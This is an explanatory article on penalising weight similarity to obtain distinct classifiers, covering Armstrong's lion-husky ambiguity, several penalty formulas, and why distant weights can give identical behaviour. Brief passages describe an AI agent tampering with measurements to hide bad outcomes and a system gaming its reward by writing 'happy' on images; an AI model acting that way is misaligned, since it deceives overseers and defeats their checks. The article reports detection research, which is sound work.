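# Penalising weight similarity to obtain distinct classifiers, and why distinct weights may still give the same behaviour

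## Why would anyone push the weights of two classifiers apart?

A weight-similarity penalty is meant to make several neural networks learn different ways of doing the same task. Researchers might want this because a set of training examples often fits more than one rule, and a network trained on them settles on one with no outward sign of which. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the company Aligned AI, described such a penalty on 17 January 2022 as one of four possible ways to get a varied set of classifiers. He raised the main objection to it in the same passage.

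A classifier is a program that takes an input, here a photograph, and returns a category. A neural network does this through a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers in those calculations that training can change. An image network may have millions of them. Listed in order, they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so we can measure the distance between two networks of the same design. Training usually starts from random weights. A training program runs labelled examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the answers are wrong or unsure. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

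A penalty is a term added to the loss to discourage some otherwise acceptable result. The weight penalty here increases as the weights of two networks become more similar. Networks trained for the same task form an ensemble, and each network is a member.

### Lions, huskies and what the labels leave open

Armstrong's *Different Way Classifiers Can Be Diverse* (2022) describes a network that must distinguish photographs of lions from photographs of huskies. The lions are yellow-brown and stand on dirt, while the huskies are white and stand on snow. A network can classify every training photograph correctly using the colour of the fur, the ground, the plants in the background, or something about the animal itself, such as the shape of its nose. Each of these is a cue, a feature of the input that a classifier can use to decide. The labels don't specify which cue the person who labelled the photographs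 had in mind.

When two cues agree in every training example, their correlation is complete. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, formally define this as a correlation between the cues that equals 1 in the training data and falls below 1 in the data on which the classifier is later used. Adding ten thousand more photographs of lions on dirt would not break the correlation. Requiring a perfect training score would not help either. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that under complete correlation, the set of all classifiers with zero training error still includes the unwanted ones.

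Incomplete correlation is a milder problem. If the training set contained a few images of lions on snow, an engineer could make those exceptions count for more in training, as a good deal of earlier research did. This method can't be used when the correlation is complete, because there are no exceptions.

The ambiguity starts to matter on shifted data, meaning inputs drawn from a different distribution from the training data. Three classifiers with identical training scores can then part company:

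| Photograph | Colour classifier | Background classifier | Animal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-brown lion on dirt (training) | lion | lion | lion |
| White husky on snow (training) | husky | husky | husky |
| Yellow-brown lion on snow | lion | husky | lion |
| Yellow-brown husky on snow | lion | husky | husky |
| White lion on snow | husky | husky | lion |

We will call all the rows together a classifier's behaviour, meaning its outputs across inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. Ordinary training fixes only the top two rows. For the rest, a network tends to use the simplest cue that works, and *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) gives this simplicity bias as the reason networks learn the wrong concept from ambiguous data. Armstrong guessed that a network trained to tell lions from huskies would use colour.

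### Several candidates instead of one

Armstrong proposed looking for several classifiers instead of one. If training could produce separate classifiers for colour, background and animal, a person could choose among them with only a few labels. If a person labels the photograph of a white lion on snow "lion", only the animal classifier fits. If the task had been about colour or terrain, the label would be "husky", and a second photograph would be needed to separate the two remaining candidates. In general, *k* yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2^*k* candidates, so choosing with certainty among eight requires at least three well-chosen labels. Training a new network from scratch on shifted data would usually require far more. Lee and colleagues found that their small set of diverse functions was critical for learning quickly from a little extra data that breaks the correlation.

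The usual reason for wanting a diverse ensemble is accuracy. Because classifiers make errors, the textbook chapter *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* recommends complementing one with another that errs on different objects, so that the combination does better than either. Armstrong's ensemble members all have perfect training scores, and combining them by vote could do harm. In the bottom row of the table, the classifiers that use colour and background outvote the one that uses the animal. The chapter also notes that attempts to measure diversity and use it explicitly in constructing an ensemble have been less successful than methods that produce it as a by-product. That comparison concerns the accuracy of the combined ensemble, though, which was not Armstrong's goal.

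What he wanted was, informally, a basis. In linear algebra a basis is a minimal set of vectors from which one can build every other vector in the space. Armstrong hoped for a collection of classifiers from which one could build any reasonably simple way of dividing the lions from the huskies, so that a newly found classifier might turn out to be 50 per cent colour, 60 per cent nose shape and minus 10 per cent plants. (The negative share belongs to a classifier that reads the plants the wrong way round and still gets the answer right, because colour and nose shape outweigh the mistake.)

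He warned against relying too heavily on the analogy, but he kept its requirement that each member be distinct from anything one could construct out of all the others. This is stricter than requiring each pair to differ. A classifier that relies half on colour and half on background differs from a pure colour classifier and from a pure background classifier, but it adds nothing to a set that already contains both. A penalty on the distance between two weight vectors does not address this requirement.

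### What a person can do with the candidates

Later work by Armstrong and his colleagues gives some idea of what choosing among the candidate classifiers looks like. They produced the candidates without a weight penalty, so their work bears on whether a set of distinct classifiers is worth having but leaves open how best to get one.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a December 2022 post, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather. They fine-tuned an existing image model on photographs they had collected of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The resulting classifier separated the training photographs perfectly, but it no longer separated tanks from forests cleanly on unlabelled photographs with less of the bias, because it had been relying on brightness. Their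 algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. A person could see how the two classifiers differed by looking at the pair of photographs on which they disagreed most, one from each side. The post shows a few rows of thirty pictures and gives no accuracy figures, so it illustrates the procedure more than it tests it.

The same ambiguity can arise in an agent's goals. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. Standard agents learn to go right, and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent that tackles this without any new reward information from the changed levels. Armstrong's post *Alignment Can Improve Generalisation*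 describes how the agent works out both candidate goals and can show a person two images, one that scores highly under each, so that the person's choice provides a single bit of information.

Armstrong compared each agent with a crude baseline that moves and jumps to the right at random. The standard agent beat the baseline by a small margin. An agent that cautiously pursued both goals doubled that margin, and the agent with one bit of human feedback more than quadrupled it.

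Armstrong uses these toy problems to stand in for a larger one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from September 2022, he described a system that earns reward for images of smiling people, all of which have the word "happy" written on them. Expression and text agree until the system gains the ability to change the text. It can then collect reward by writing "happy" on images of unsmiling people, unless somebody has noticed the two candidate goals and picked the right one.

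The same problem arises in overseeing AI systems. People may judge an AI agent's work by a set of measurements that the agent can sometimes tamper with to hide a bad outcome. Daniels and colleagues tested their method on two tasks of this kind. On trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome was good" are completely correlated, and a classifier trained there may have learned either. On the harder, untrusted data, the measurements can look good when the outcome was bad. Choosing between the candidate classifiers doesn't even require labels. In these tasks the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so wherever the candidates disagree, the one that answers "bad" is the one to keep.

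With small language models of 350 million and one billion parameters, the candidate-based method came within one per cent of the best specialised tampering detector on the first task, by a standard score for ranking real successes above fake ones. On the second task, it clearly beat the baseline methods. The specialised detector scored higher on both tasks, but the candidate-based method did not use the untrusted measurements. That could be an advantage if an agent were careful enough to leave no trace of failed attempts.

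All of this depends on the set containing the intended rule. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that members can learn to disagree over unrelated features while still doing well on the labelled data. For example, a person choosing between a classifier of colour and a classifier of image borders gains nothing if neither is the intended rule.

### Four routes to a varied set

Armstrong's post sets out four ways to obtain the collection, roughly from the easiest to the least practicable.

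One way to seek distinct classifiers is to train the same kind of network several times from different random weights, perhaps on different subsets of the photographs, and hope that the results differ. Anyone who can train one classifier can do this, and a reader commenting under Armstrong's post pointed out that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already made it a standard technique. Armstrong thought it unsound in theory because it relies on luck and on local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change improves. He expected every run to produce a classifier that separates white from yellow-brown, or something close to it. Even at a separate minimum, the classifier might rely almost entirely on colour and only slightly on nose shape, so it would barely differ from one that uses colour alone.

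Some evidence already supported his view. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, reported that accurate models trained on labelled data tend to make similar predictions. Random starts still have some use, because the method of Daniels and colleagues amplifies the small differences they produce.

The weight penalty is meant to give the two classifiers distinct internal structure. Every good classifier gives the same answers on the training photographs, so a term that rewarded different answers there would reward mistakes. The difference has to come from somewhere else, and comparing weights takes no further photographs and almost no computation. Armstrong proposed training two networks, C₁ with weights w₁ and C₂ with weights w₂, each to minimise its own classification loss, while adding a term "like" −‖v₁ − v₂‖ to the total. (The v's appear to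 be a slip for w's.) This term is minus the distance between the two weight vectors, so the loss falls as the weights move apart.

Armstrong credited this approach with forcing the search into a larger space, beyond the local minima that random starts depend on. But he called it theoretically unsatisfactory because both networks might end up as colour classifiers, "classifying the same colour in two very different ways". For instance, one might respond to the fur in the middle of the picture and the other to the average colour of the whole frame, or both might do the same calculation with their weights arranged differently. The penalty term compares the networks' positions in weight space, but Armstrong wanted a difference in the lower rows of the table.

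Independence can also be defined by the classifiers' results on another set of images, rather than by the networks themselves. Given an unlabelled set U of varied animal photographs, two classifiers count as independent if they give similar answers on lions and huskies but distinct answers on U. One strict version requires that knowing C₁'s answer for a picture in U does not help predict C₂'s. Another extracts concepts such as fur, tree and sky from U, then makes each classifier use different concepts that are as uncorrelated as possible. Armstrong called this approach a promising area for research, and his later work pursued it.

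He gave a further reason for it in the AXRP interview. Consider pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, always two zeros or always two ones. People see two cues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because any stroke of either digit is enough to classify the picture. Adding pictures with a zero above a one makes the division between top and bottom matter, while adding pictures that mix the left and right halves of digits would make a different division matter. Neither the original training pictures nor a distance between weights shows which division matters, so a penalty that succeeded in separating two members might only lead one to use the left curve of a zero and the other to use the right curve of the same zero.

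**Distinctness on all conceivable images.** If U contained every possible image, the same definition would yield a maximal collection, covering all the ways lion-husky classifiers can differ. Armstrong called this idea clearly intractable as stated and was not sure that any tractable version exists, but he kept it in mind while working on the other ideas.

One reader of the post suggested comparing how two models rank a large sample of items, but noted that training could defeat this measure. On an easy problem, a network could solve the task in any way and then reverse the order of the items within each class. The same reader also suggested training a third classifier on the internal features of both models and measuring how far it outperforms the originals. Another reader proposed a fifth route, which is to learn a general description of the images without labels and use it to judge the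 classifiers' diversity. This reader thought the lion and husky images alone might be enough to some extent, but that most current methods would probably benefit heavily from a more diverse collection.

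## How is a weight penalty written, and what does training do with it?

Armstrong specified only the distance term. Other researchers have written such penalties out in full, mostly for other purposes, and they measure similarity in quite different ways. Making the weights larger is enough to improve the score on some of these measures, while others are close to their best value before training begins.

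Let w be the weights of one member and v the weights of the other. L(w) and L(v) are their ordinary classification losses on the training photographs, and S(w, v) is a number that rises as the two weight vectors become more similar. The members train together on the joint loss

J(w, v) = L(w) + L(v) + λ S(w, v)

where λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 the members have no effect on each other, and the result is an ordinary ensemble trained from random starts. Many papers subtract λ times a measure of difference instead, which comes to the same thing.

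Two separate classification losses suit Armstrong's purpose better than a single shared one, because he needs every member to be a working classifier by itself. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) uses a general formula with one classification loss for the members' average prediction. Under that formula, one member could call a lion a husky as long as the other was confident enough to keep the average prediction correct.

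### One training step

At each step the training program takes a batch of photographs, runs both members on it and computes the gradient of each classification loss. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The program then computes the gradient of S from w and v alone, and updates both members:

w ← w − η[∇L(w) + λ∇S(w, v)]

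v ← v − η[∇L(v) + λ∇S(w, v)]

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step, and ∇S is the gradient with respect to the weights of the member being updated. The photographs affect only the first term in each bracket, so for given weights the penalty contributes the same update whatever images are in the batch.

Early in training the classification gradients are usually large, and the members mostly learn to separate lions from huskies. Once both members do this confidently, those gradients shrink and the penalty has more influence on the weights. It then moves them mainly in directions that barely affect the classification loss, because the classification gradients oppose movement that would raise it. Training settles, if at all, where the two terms in each bracket cancel out.

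With this kind of penalty, the members still need different random starts. S is symmetric in the two members, so if they started with identical weights and trained on identical batches, they would receive identical updates and never separate. The program also has to hold all the members in memory at once, whereas it could train the members of an ordinary ensemble one after another.

### The main forms

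The table gives the penalties for two members. Here c is the cosine of the angle between w and v, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A hat marks a vector scaled to length one, and w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. Training subtracts the gradient, so it moves the weights in the direction opposite to the one in the last column.

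| Form | Similarity term S(w, v) | Gradient with respect to w |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −‖w − v‖ | −(w − v) / ‖w − v‖ |
| Squared distance | −‖w − v‖² | −2(w − v) |
| Squared cosine | c² | (2c / ‖w‖)(v̂ − cŵ) |
| Log-determinant | −log[‖w‖²‖v‖²(1 − c²)] | −2w⊥ / ‖w⊥‖² |
| Kernel repulsion | log(1 + k), with k = exp(−‖w − v‖² / h) | −(2/h)(w − v) k / (1 + k) |
| Unequal lengths | −(‖w‖ − ‖v‖)² / 4 | −½(‖w‖ − ‖v‖)ŵ |

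Both distance forms push the members apart along the line between them. The push is constant with Armstrong's unsquared distance, while with the squared distance it grows as the members separate.

The squared cosine penalty compares only the directions of two classifiers' weights. A program flattens each classifier's weight matrices into one long vector, scales each vector to length one, and squares their dot product. The penalty is highest when the vectors point in the same or opposite directions and lowest when they are at a right angle. Its gradient with respect to a weight vector is perpendicular to that vector, so it turns the vector without directly lengthening it. The gradient is largest when the vectors are 45 degrees apart and shrinks as the angle approaches 0 or 90 degrees.

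Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, applied this penalty to a mixture-of-experts language model. Each layer of such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Kim sums the squared cosines over all pairs of experts, whereas Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, average over pairs. With 32 members there are 496 pairs, so the same λ would weight the penalty 496 times as heavily in a sum as in an average. Published values of λ are therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

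The log-determinant form compares all the members at once. Mehrtens and colleagues, who call it WeightCos, stack the members' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix Θ and reward a large log det(ΘΘᵀ). The product ΘΘᵀ is the Gram matrix, the table of the vectors' dot products with one another, and its determinant is the squared volume of the box they span. This volume is zero whenever one vector is a weighted sum of the others, even if every pair is far apart. The penalty pushes each member along the part of its weight vector that no weighted sum of the others can produce.

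That resembles Armstrong's demand that each classifier be distinct from anything one could build out of the rest, but only where weights are concerned. A weight vector halfway between those of a colour classifier and a background classifier need not give a classifier that relies half on each. It may hardly classify at all. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) notes from earlier research that the straight line between two independently trained networks passes through a region of high loss.

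Kernel repulsion comes from Bayesian statistics, where the aim is to have the members represent the whole range of weights that the data leave plausible. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, measure the closeness of two members with a kernel k, a function that equals 1 when the weights coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Each member moves towards weights that are more probable given the data, minus a repulsion term:

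Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

For two members, this is the gradient in the table. Dividing by the summed kernel values makes the repulsion an estimate of how crowded the members are at that point. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that, with this form, the ensemble approaches the true Bayesian distribution as the number of members goes to infinity. The penalty strength is therefore fixed by the theory, whereas in the other methods it is set by trial and error. If L is the average loss over N training examples, as is common, the matching value of λ is 1/N.

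The width h sets the range of the repulsion. If h is far too small, the members don't affect each other, and if it is far too large, the repulsion is weak everywhere. D'Angelo and Fortuin set h from the median distance between members and kept adjusting it during training, which worked better for them than a fixed value.

The last row of the table has the least to do with direction. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained small ensembles of networks that estimate the future reward of each action in a game. They took the length ℓᵢ of each network's weight vector and rewarded inequality between the lengths, borrowing four of their five measures from the economics of income:

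- the Gini coefficient, Σᵢ Σⱼ |ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ| / (2N²ℓ̄), where N is the number of networks and ℓ̄ their mean length
- the Theil index, the average of (ℓᵢ/ℓ̄) ln(ℓᵢ/ℓ̄)
- the variance of the logarithms of the lengths
- the Atkinson index, which is one minus the ratio of a generalised mean of the lengths to the ordinary mean

The row in the table comes from the fifth measure, MeanVector, which is the squared gap between a network's length and the mean length. For networks of length 10 and 30, the Gini coefficient is 0.25 and MeanVector is 100. Doubling both lengths leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.25 and raises MeanVector to 400. All five measures push a network's weights straight outwards or inwards, so the angle between two networks stays the same. Two networks pointing in the same direction would score well if one were three times as long as the other.

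Other penalties work layer by layer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one for ensembles meant to resist deliberately altered inputs. It finds the input directions that a layer of one member amplifies most (its top singular vectors), feeds them to the corresponding layer of another member, and penalises long outputs. This comes closer to comparing what the two layers do than taking a dot product of their weights. But because the penalty uses raw output length, a layer can also lower it by shrinking its weights.

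### Why the distance can grow without limit

A classification loss cannot fall below zero, but a penalty equal to minus the distance between the weights can decrease without limit, so the joint loss may have no minimum.

With the squared form of the penalty, each step multiplies the gap w − v by 1 + 4ηλ if the classification loss does not counteract it. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the gap grows by 0.4 per cent a step, doubles in about 174 steps, and after ten thousand steps is about 10¹⁷ times its initial size.

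The classification loss usually limits how far the penalty can push the weights, because large arbitrary changes to them ruin a classifier. But in many networks, multiplying the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number does not change the outputs. This rescaling can make the weights arbitrarily large while the classification loss stays constant.

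The standard defence against large weights is weight decay, an extra term μ‖w‖² for each member, where μ is a small constant. Suppose w grows by rescaling while v stays put. Once w is very long, ‖w − v‖² is nearly the same as ‖w‖², and the terms that matter add up to

μ‖w‖² − λ‖w − v‖² ≈ (μ − λ)‖w‖²

If λ is greater than μ, weight decay cannot prevent the total from falling without limit. The threshold is lower, at λ = μ/2, when both members grow in opposite directions, because the squared distance between them is four times the squared length of either. Mehrtens and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.0002. With a setting like that, even a squared-distance penalty with a strength of 0.001 would be too strong.

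A toy network with one hidden unit and two weights multiplies a positive input by 2 and then by 3. A second network with weights 200 and 0.03 gives the same output, six times the input. Two copies of the first network have a squared distance of 0, but replacing one copy with the second network raises this to about 39,200. With μ = 0.001 and λ = 0.002, the replacement adds about 40 to the loss through weight decay and subtracts about 78 through the similarity penalty. Training would favour the replacement, although the outputs are the same. With λ = 0.0005, the penalty would subtract only about 20, so training would not favour it.

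Armstrong's unsquared version is safer. It also keeps each member's usual "regularisations", which would normally include weight decay. *Different Way Classifiers Can Be Diverse* doesn't discuss the point, but whether the penalty is squared determines whether a finite minimum exists. Along the same path, the decay term μ‖w‖² eventually outgrows λ‖w‖, and the total is lowest when w has a length of about λ/2μ, which is 250 for λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.0002. The weights stop growing, but the penalty has still rewarded length.

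A distance penalty adds to the growth in weights that ordinary training already produces. Fort and colleagues observed that weights move outwards from zero during training with the usual classification loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers it already gets right.

The same loophole appears when a penalty compares the outputs of units inside one network. In *WLD-Reg*, Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023) point out that a network could trivially minimise their distance-based similarity by making all the outputs of a layer large and undoing this with small weights in the next layer, so they added a second term that penalises large outputs. They also note that a network could satisfy an earlier penalty, based on covariance, by doing the opposite and shrinking all the outputs.

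The other weight penalties differ in how much they reward length:

- WeightCos still rewards it, because its formula does not scale the vectors to length one. The reward grows only with the logarithm of the length, so any amount of weight decay stops it, at a squared length of λ/μ when one member grows alone.
- Kernel repulsion with a fixed width has a floor. For two members the term lies between log 2 and 0, and once they are several widths apart there is almost nothing left to gain.
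- The squared cosine ignores overall length altogether. Multiplying every weight in a member by ten leaves it unchanged.

Ignoring length prevents the runaway, but the penalty can still fall without any change in the networks' behaviour. Rescaling a single hidden unit changes some weights more than others, so it changes the weight vector's direction as well as its length. In the toy example, the squared cosine between the two networks' weight vectors falls from 1 to 0.31 while their outputs remain identical.

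### Most networks start almost at right angles

The squared cosine has a different weakness, which is that it starts near zero for two separately initialised networks. For two random vectors in P dimensions, we can choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If the second vector is scaled to length one, its first coordinate is then the cosine between the two. The squares of its P coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/P, and the cosine is typically about 1/√P in size.

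ResNet-20, a small image network that both Mehrtens and Fort used, has roughly 270,000 weights. That gives a typical starting cosine of about 0.002, or an angle within about a tenth of a degree of 90. The squared cosine is around four millionths, so even with λ = 3 the penalty adds about 0.00001 to the joint loss, while the classification loss of a network guessing among ten classes is about 2.3. Larger networks start closer to a right angle. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, give the average absolute cosine as √(2/(πP)), which is about 0.0002 for the P = 14 million numbers they compare.

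The calculation assumes that weights are drawn at random around zero. Some networks also contain scale factors that all start at one, so the weights of any two members share a component from the start.

Fort and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and of a smaller network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Although the copies learned the same task from the same photographs, their weight vectors were still "essentially orthogonal" (at right angles) after training. A cosine penalty would have had very little to correct at the start or end of training.

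Kim's experts overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap was small. Without any penalty, the mean squared cosine between trained experts was 0.00054, or a cosine of about 0.023. For random vectors with about a million weights each, the squared cosine would be near one millionth. Adding the penalty raised the overlap instead of lowering it.

Weights can also be at right angles simply because of how they are set up. LoRA adapters are small trainable changes to a frozen network, each written as a product BA of two thin matrices. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.026 between adapters trained from different random starts, and attributes this low value to A, which starts at random and hardly changes in training. The adapters still computed nearly the same function.

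Adapters trained separately can still overlap. Watanabe and colleagues found a mean absolute cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained for the same task on the same frozen network from different random starts. Models that share part of their training history can overlap too. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), language models branch off from a common, partly trained model and continue training on different mixtures of data. Their later changes have pairwise cosines of about 0.24 to 0.27, compared with 0.0001 or less for random directions. After the drift inherited from the common model is subtracted, the cosines fall to slightly below zero.

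The overlap is greatest when the members have almost no freedom to differ. Gillis and Spadon trained 32 linear heads on one frozen image network. Each head is a single layer that turns the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image, into class scores. The heads started from different random weights and ended almost parallel, with a mean absolute cosine of about 0.96. This is probably because a linear head has no hidden units to arrange differently, and its classification loss on fixed features has no separate local minima, so training moves the heads towards much the same weights from any start.

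Here the squared-cosine penalty had a large effect, reducing the mean absolute cosine to about 0.02 at λ = 3. Each head has only 1,280 weights, for which the random-vector formula gives 0.022, so the penalty left the heads at roughly the angles expected by chance. On a frozen text network, the heads were less parallel before the penalty, with a mean absolute cosine of about 0.79, and the penalty reduced this to about 0.09.

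## Why can networks with distant weights make the same decisions?

Two networks whose weight vectors are far apart, or at right angles, can still classify every photograph the same way. They may compute the same function, since many different sets of weights can do so. Or they may compute different functions that detect the same cue in different parts of the picture. Armstrong's worry about two classifiers of the same colour covers both cases, but a fix for one would not fix the other.

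### The same function with different weights

A reparametrisation is a change of weights that leaves a network's outputs the same on every input. A small network can show the two best-known kinds. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The first unit has input weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). The output weights are 1 and −1, so the network computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

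| Version | Input weights of the two units | Output weights | Distance from original | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Units swapped | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | −1, 1 | √12 ≈ 3.5 | −0.5 |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.1, −1 | about 9 | 0.6 |

All three versions compute the same function. For the input (3, 2), the original computes 3 − 2, the swapped version −2 + 3, and the rescaled version 0.1 × 30 − 2, and each gives 1. The swap works with any activation rule the units share, because each unit keeps its output weight. Rescaling needs a rule like ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

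A hidden layer of *h* units has *h*! orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply. Two units have 2 orderings, and ten have about 3.6 million. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10^3498 orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units and 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82.

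In a wide layer, shuffling the units usually produces a weight vector almost at right angles to the original. The weights of different units point in nearly unrelated directions, so when the shuffle pairs each unit with a different one, the products of their weights sum to roughly zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between the two weight vectors is then about √2 times the length of the original. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of trained networks were almost at right angles to one another, but the same would be true of a network and its shuffled copy.

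A penalty can rescale a network's weights gradually, since every intermediate scaling factor also leaves the outputs unchanged. No such path joins two orderings of the units, but separate training runs can still produce different orderings because their random starts already put the units in different orders. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, treat all orderings as equally likely outcomes of ordinary training. They leave rescaling out of their analysis because ordinary training tends to settle on balanced weights. That reasoning may not apply to training with a distance penalty, which rewards imbalance.

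Several researchers have rejected weight distance on these grounds. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) wanted a set of classifiers that rely on different patterns. They chose not to push the classifiers' parameters apart because two networks can be equivalent under permutations and scalings. In *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles to predict quantities in particle physics, and moved the kernel repulsion from the weights to the outputs because large networks with different weights may encode the same function. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) notes, in discussing weight decay, that even the length of a weight vector is not a property of the function.

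Newer architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models, have their own reparametrisations. In these models, a gate scores each expert for the current input and turns the scores into shares of the output. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, point out that reordering the experts along with their gate weights does not change the model's output. Adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights has no effect either, because it shifts all the scores equally and leaves the shares the same. The vector can be any length, so a distance penalty between two such models could fall without limit through changes to the gate alone. Tran and colleagues prove that, outside some degenerate cases, the gate has no other symmetries, though each expert's hidden units can also be reordered and rescaled.

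One way to try to remove the reparametrisations is to fix some of each unit's weights at constant random values, choosing a different selection for each unit, so that no two units can be swapped exactly. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may be less effective than it seems. The inputs to a layer usually vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If inputs with *d* coordinates stay within a *k*-dimensional subspace, a unit's response depends only on the part of its weight vector inside that subspace. Changing the weight vector in the other *d* − *k* directions does not affect the unit's response to any input that occurs.

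Units with different fixed weights can therefore often compute exactly the same functions on the data, though some need larger weights to do so. In an example from Bürgin and colleagues, a unit with no access to one pixel might recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels nearby. The outputs match on the inputs the network receives but can differ substantially on others, so this is no longer strictly a reparametrisation.

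### Different functions that use the same cue

Suppose each picture consists of three numbers: the colours of a left and a right patch of fur, and the shape of the muzzle. Yellow-brown fur and a lion's muzzle count as 1, white fur and a husky's muzzle as −1. Every lion in the training set is (1, 1, 1) and every husky is (−1, −1, −1). A linear classifier multiplies the three numbers by its weights, adds the results, and outputs "lion" if the total is positive.

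Three classifiers have weights w = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and u = (0, 0, 1). The first uses only the left patch, the second only the right patch and the third only the muzzle. All three have perfect training scores.

| Picture | Numbers | w (left patch) | v (right patch) | u (muzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-brown lion (training) | (1, 1, 1) | lion | lion | lion |
| White husky (training) | (−1, −1, −1) | husky | husky | husky |
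| Yellow-brown husky | (1, 1, −1) | lion | lion | husky |
| White lion | (−1, −1, 1) | husky | husky | lion |
| Lion, left side yellow-brown, right side white | (1, −1, 1) | lion | husky | lion |

The weight vectors all have length 1, and each pair is at right angles and √2 apart. All six penalties described earlier therefore give the two colour classifiers, w and v, the same score as either colour classifier paired with the muzzle classifier. Yet w and v agree on every animal that is a single colour, including the yellow-brown husky, which both get wrong.

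These classifiers have no hidden units to reorder or rescale, so removing every symmetry from the architecture would not help. The weights w and v also give different functions, since they classify the two-coloured lion in the last row differently. A person choosing between w and v could decide which side of the animal the classifier uses, but not whether it uses colour or shape.

A distance penalty can even favour a pair of colour classifiers over a pair that uses different cues. The total is the sum of the three weights on a training lion and minus that sum on a training husky. The classification loss depends on nothing else, so each classifier's weights can change freely as long as their sum stays the same. For example, changing w to (11, −10, 0) and v to (−10, 11, 0) keeps each sum at 1, and both classifiers still classify the yellow-brown husky as a lion, with the same total as before.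 But the distance between them rises from 1.4 to 29.7. Weight decay would limit this growth, and a squared cosine penalty would also count against it because the new vectors are almost opposite. However, the squared cosine was already at its minimum for the original w and v, which also both misclassify the husky.

In photographs, many classifiers with distant weights can make the same decisions. If an animal's fur covers a hundred patches of the same colour, a hundred linear classifiers can each use the colour of a different patch, and their weights will all be at right angles to one another. How often two linear classifiers agree depends on both the angle between their weights and how the inputs vary together.

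### What the next layer can undo

Many penalties compare one layer at a time, but the next layer can cancel a difference between two networks. For example, two networks could each have a hidden layer of two units, without ReLU to keep the arithmetic simple. The first network's hidden layer outputs (*c*, *m*), where *c* is colour and *m* is muzzle shape, and its output layer returns the first number. The second network's hidden layer outputs (*m*, −*c*), and its output layer returns the second number with the sign reversed, so both networks give *c*.

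The two networks' hidden outputs are at right angles for every possible picture, because *cm* − *mc* = 0, so a penalty on the hidden layer would be fully satisfied. Their full weight vectors are also at right angles. Yet both networks are pure colour classifiers that output *c*, because the output layer turns the information back.

Right angles between weight matrices don't guarantee right angles between the layers' outputs either. When the squared cosine penalty flattens two matrices W₁ and W₂ into vectors, their dot product equals the trace of W₁ᵀW₂, which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. For an input x, the dot product of the two layers' outputs is

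(W₁x) · (W₂x) = xᵀW₁ᵀW₂x

and this depends on the off-diagonal entries too, and on how much each diagonal entry counts for that particular input. Kim makes this argument about the experts in a language model, although the paper describes the trace as the sum of all the entries. Each of those experts takes 512 inputs, so W₁ᵀW₂ has 262,144 entries, and the penalty fixes a single sum of 512 of them.

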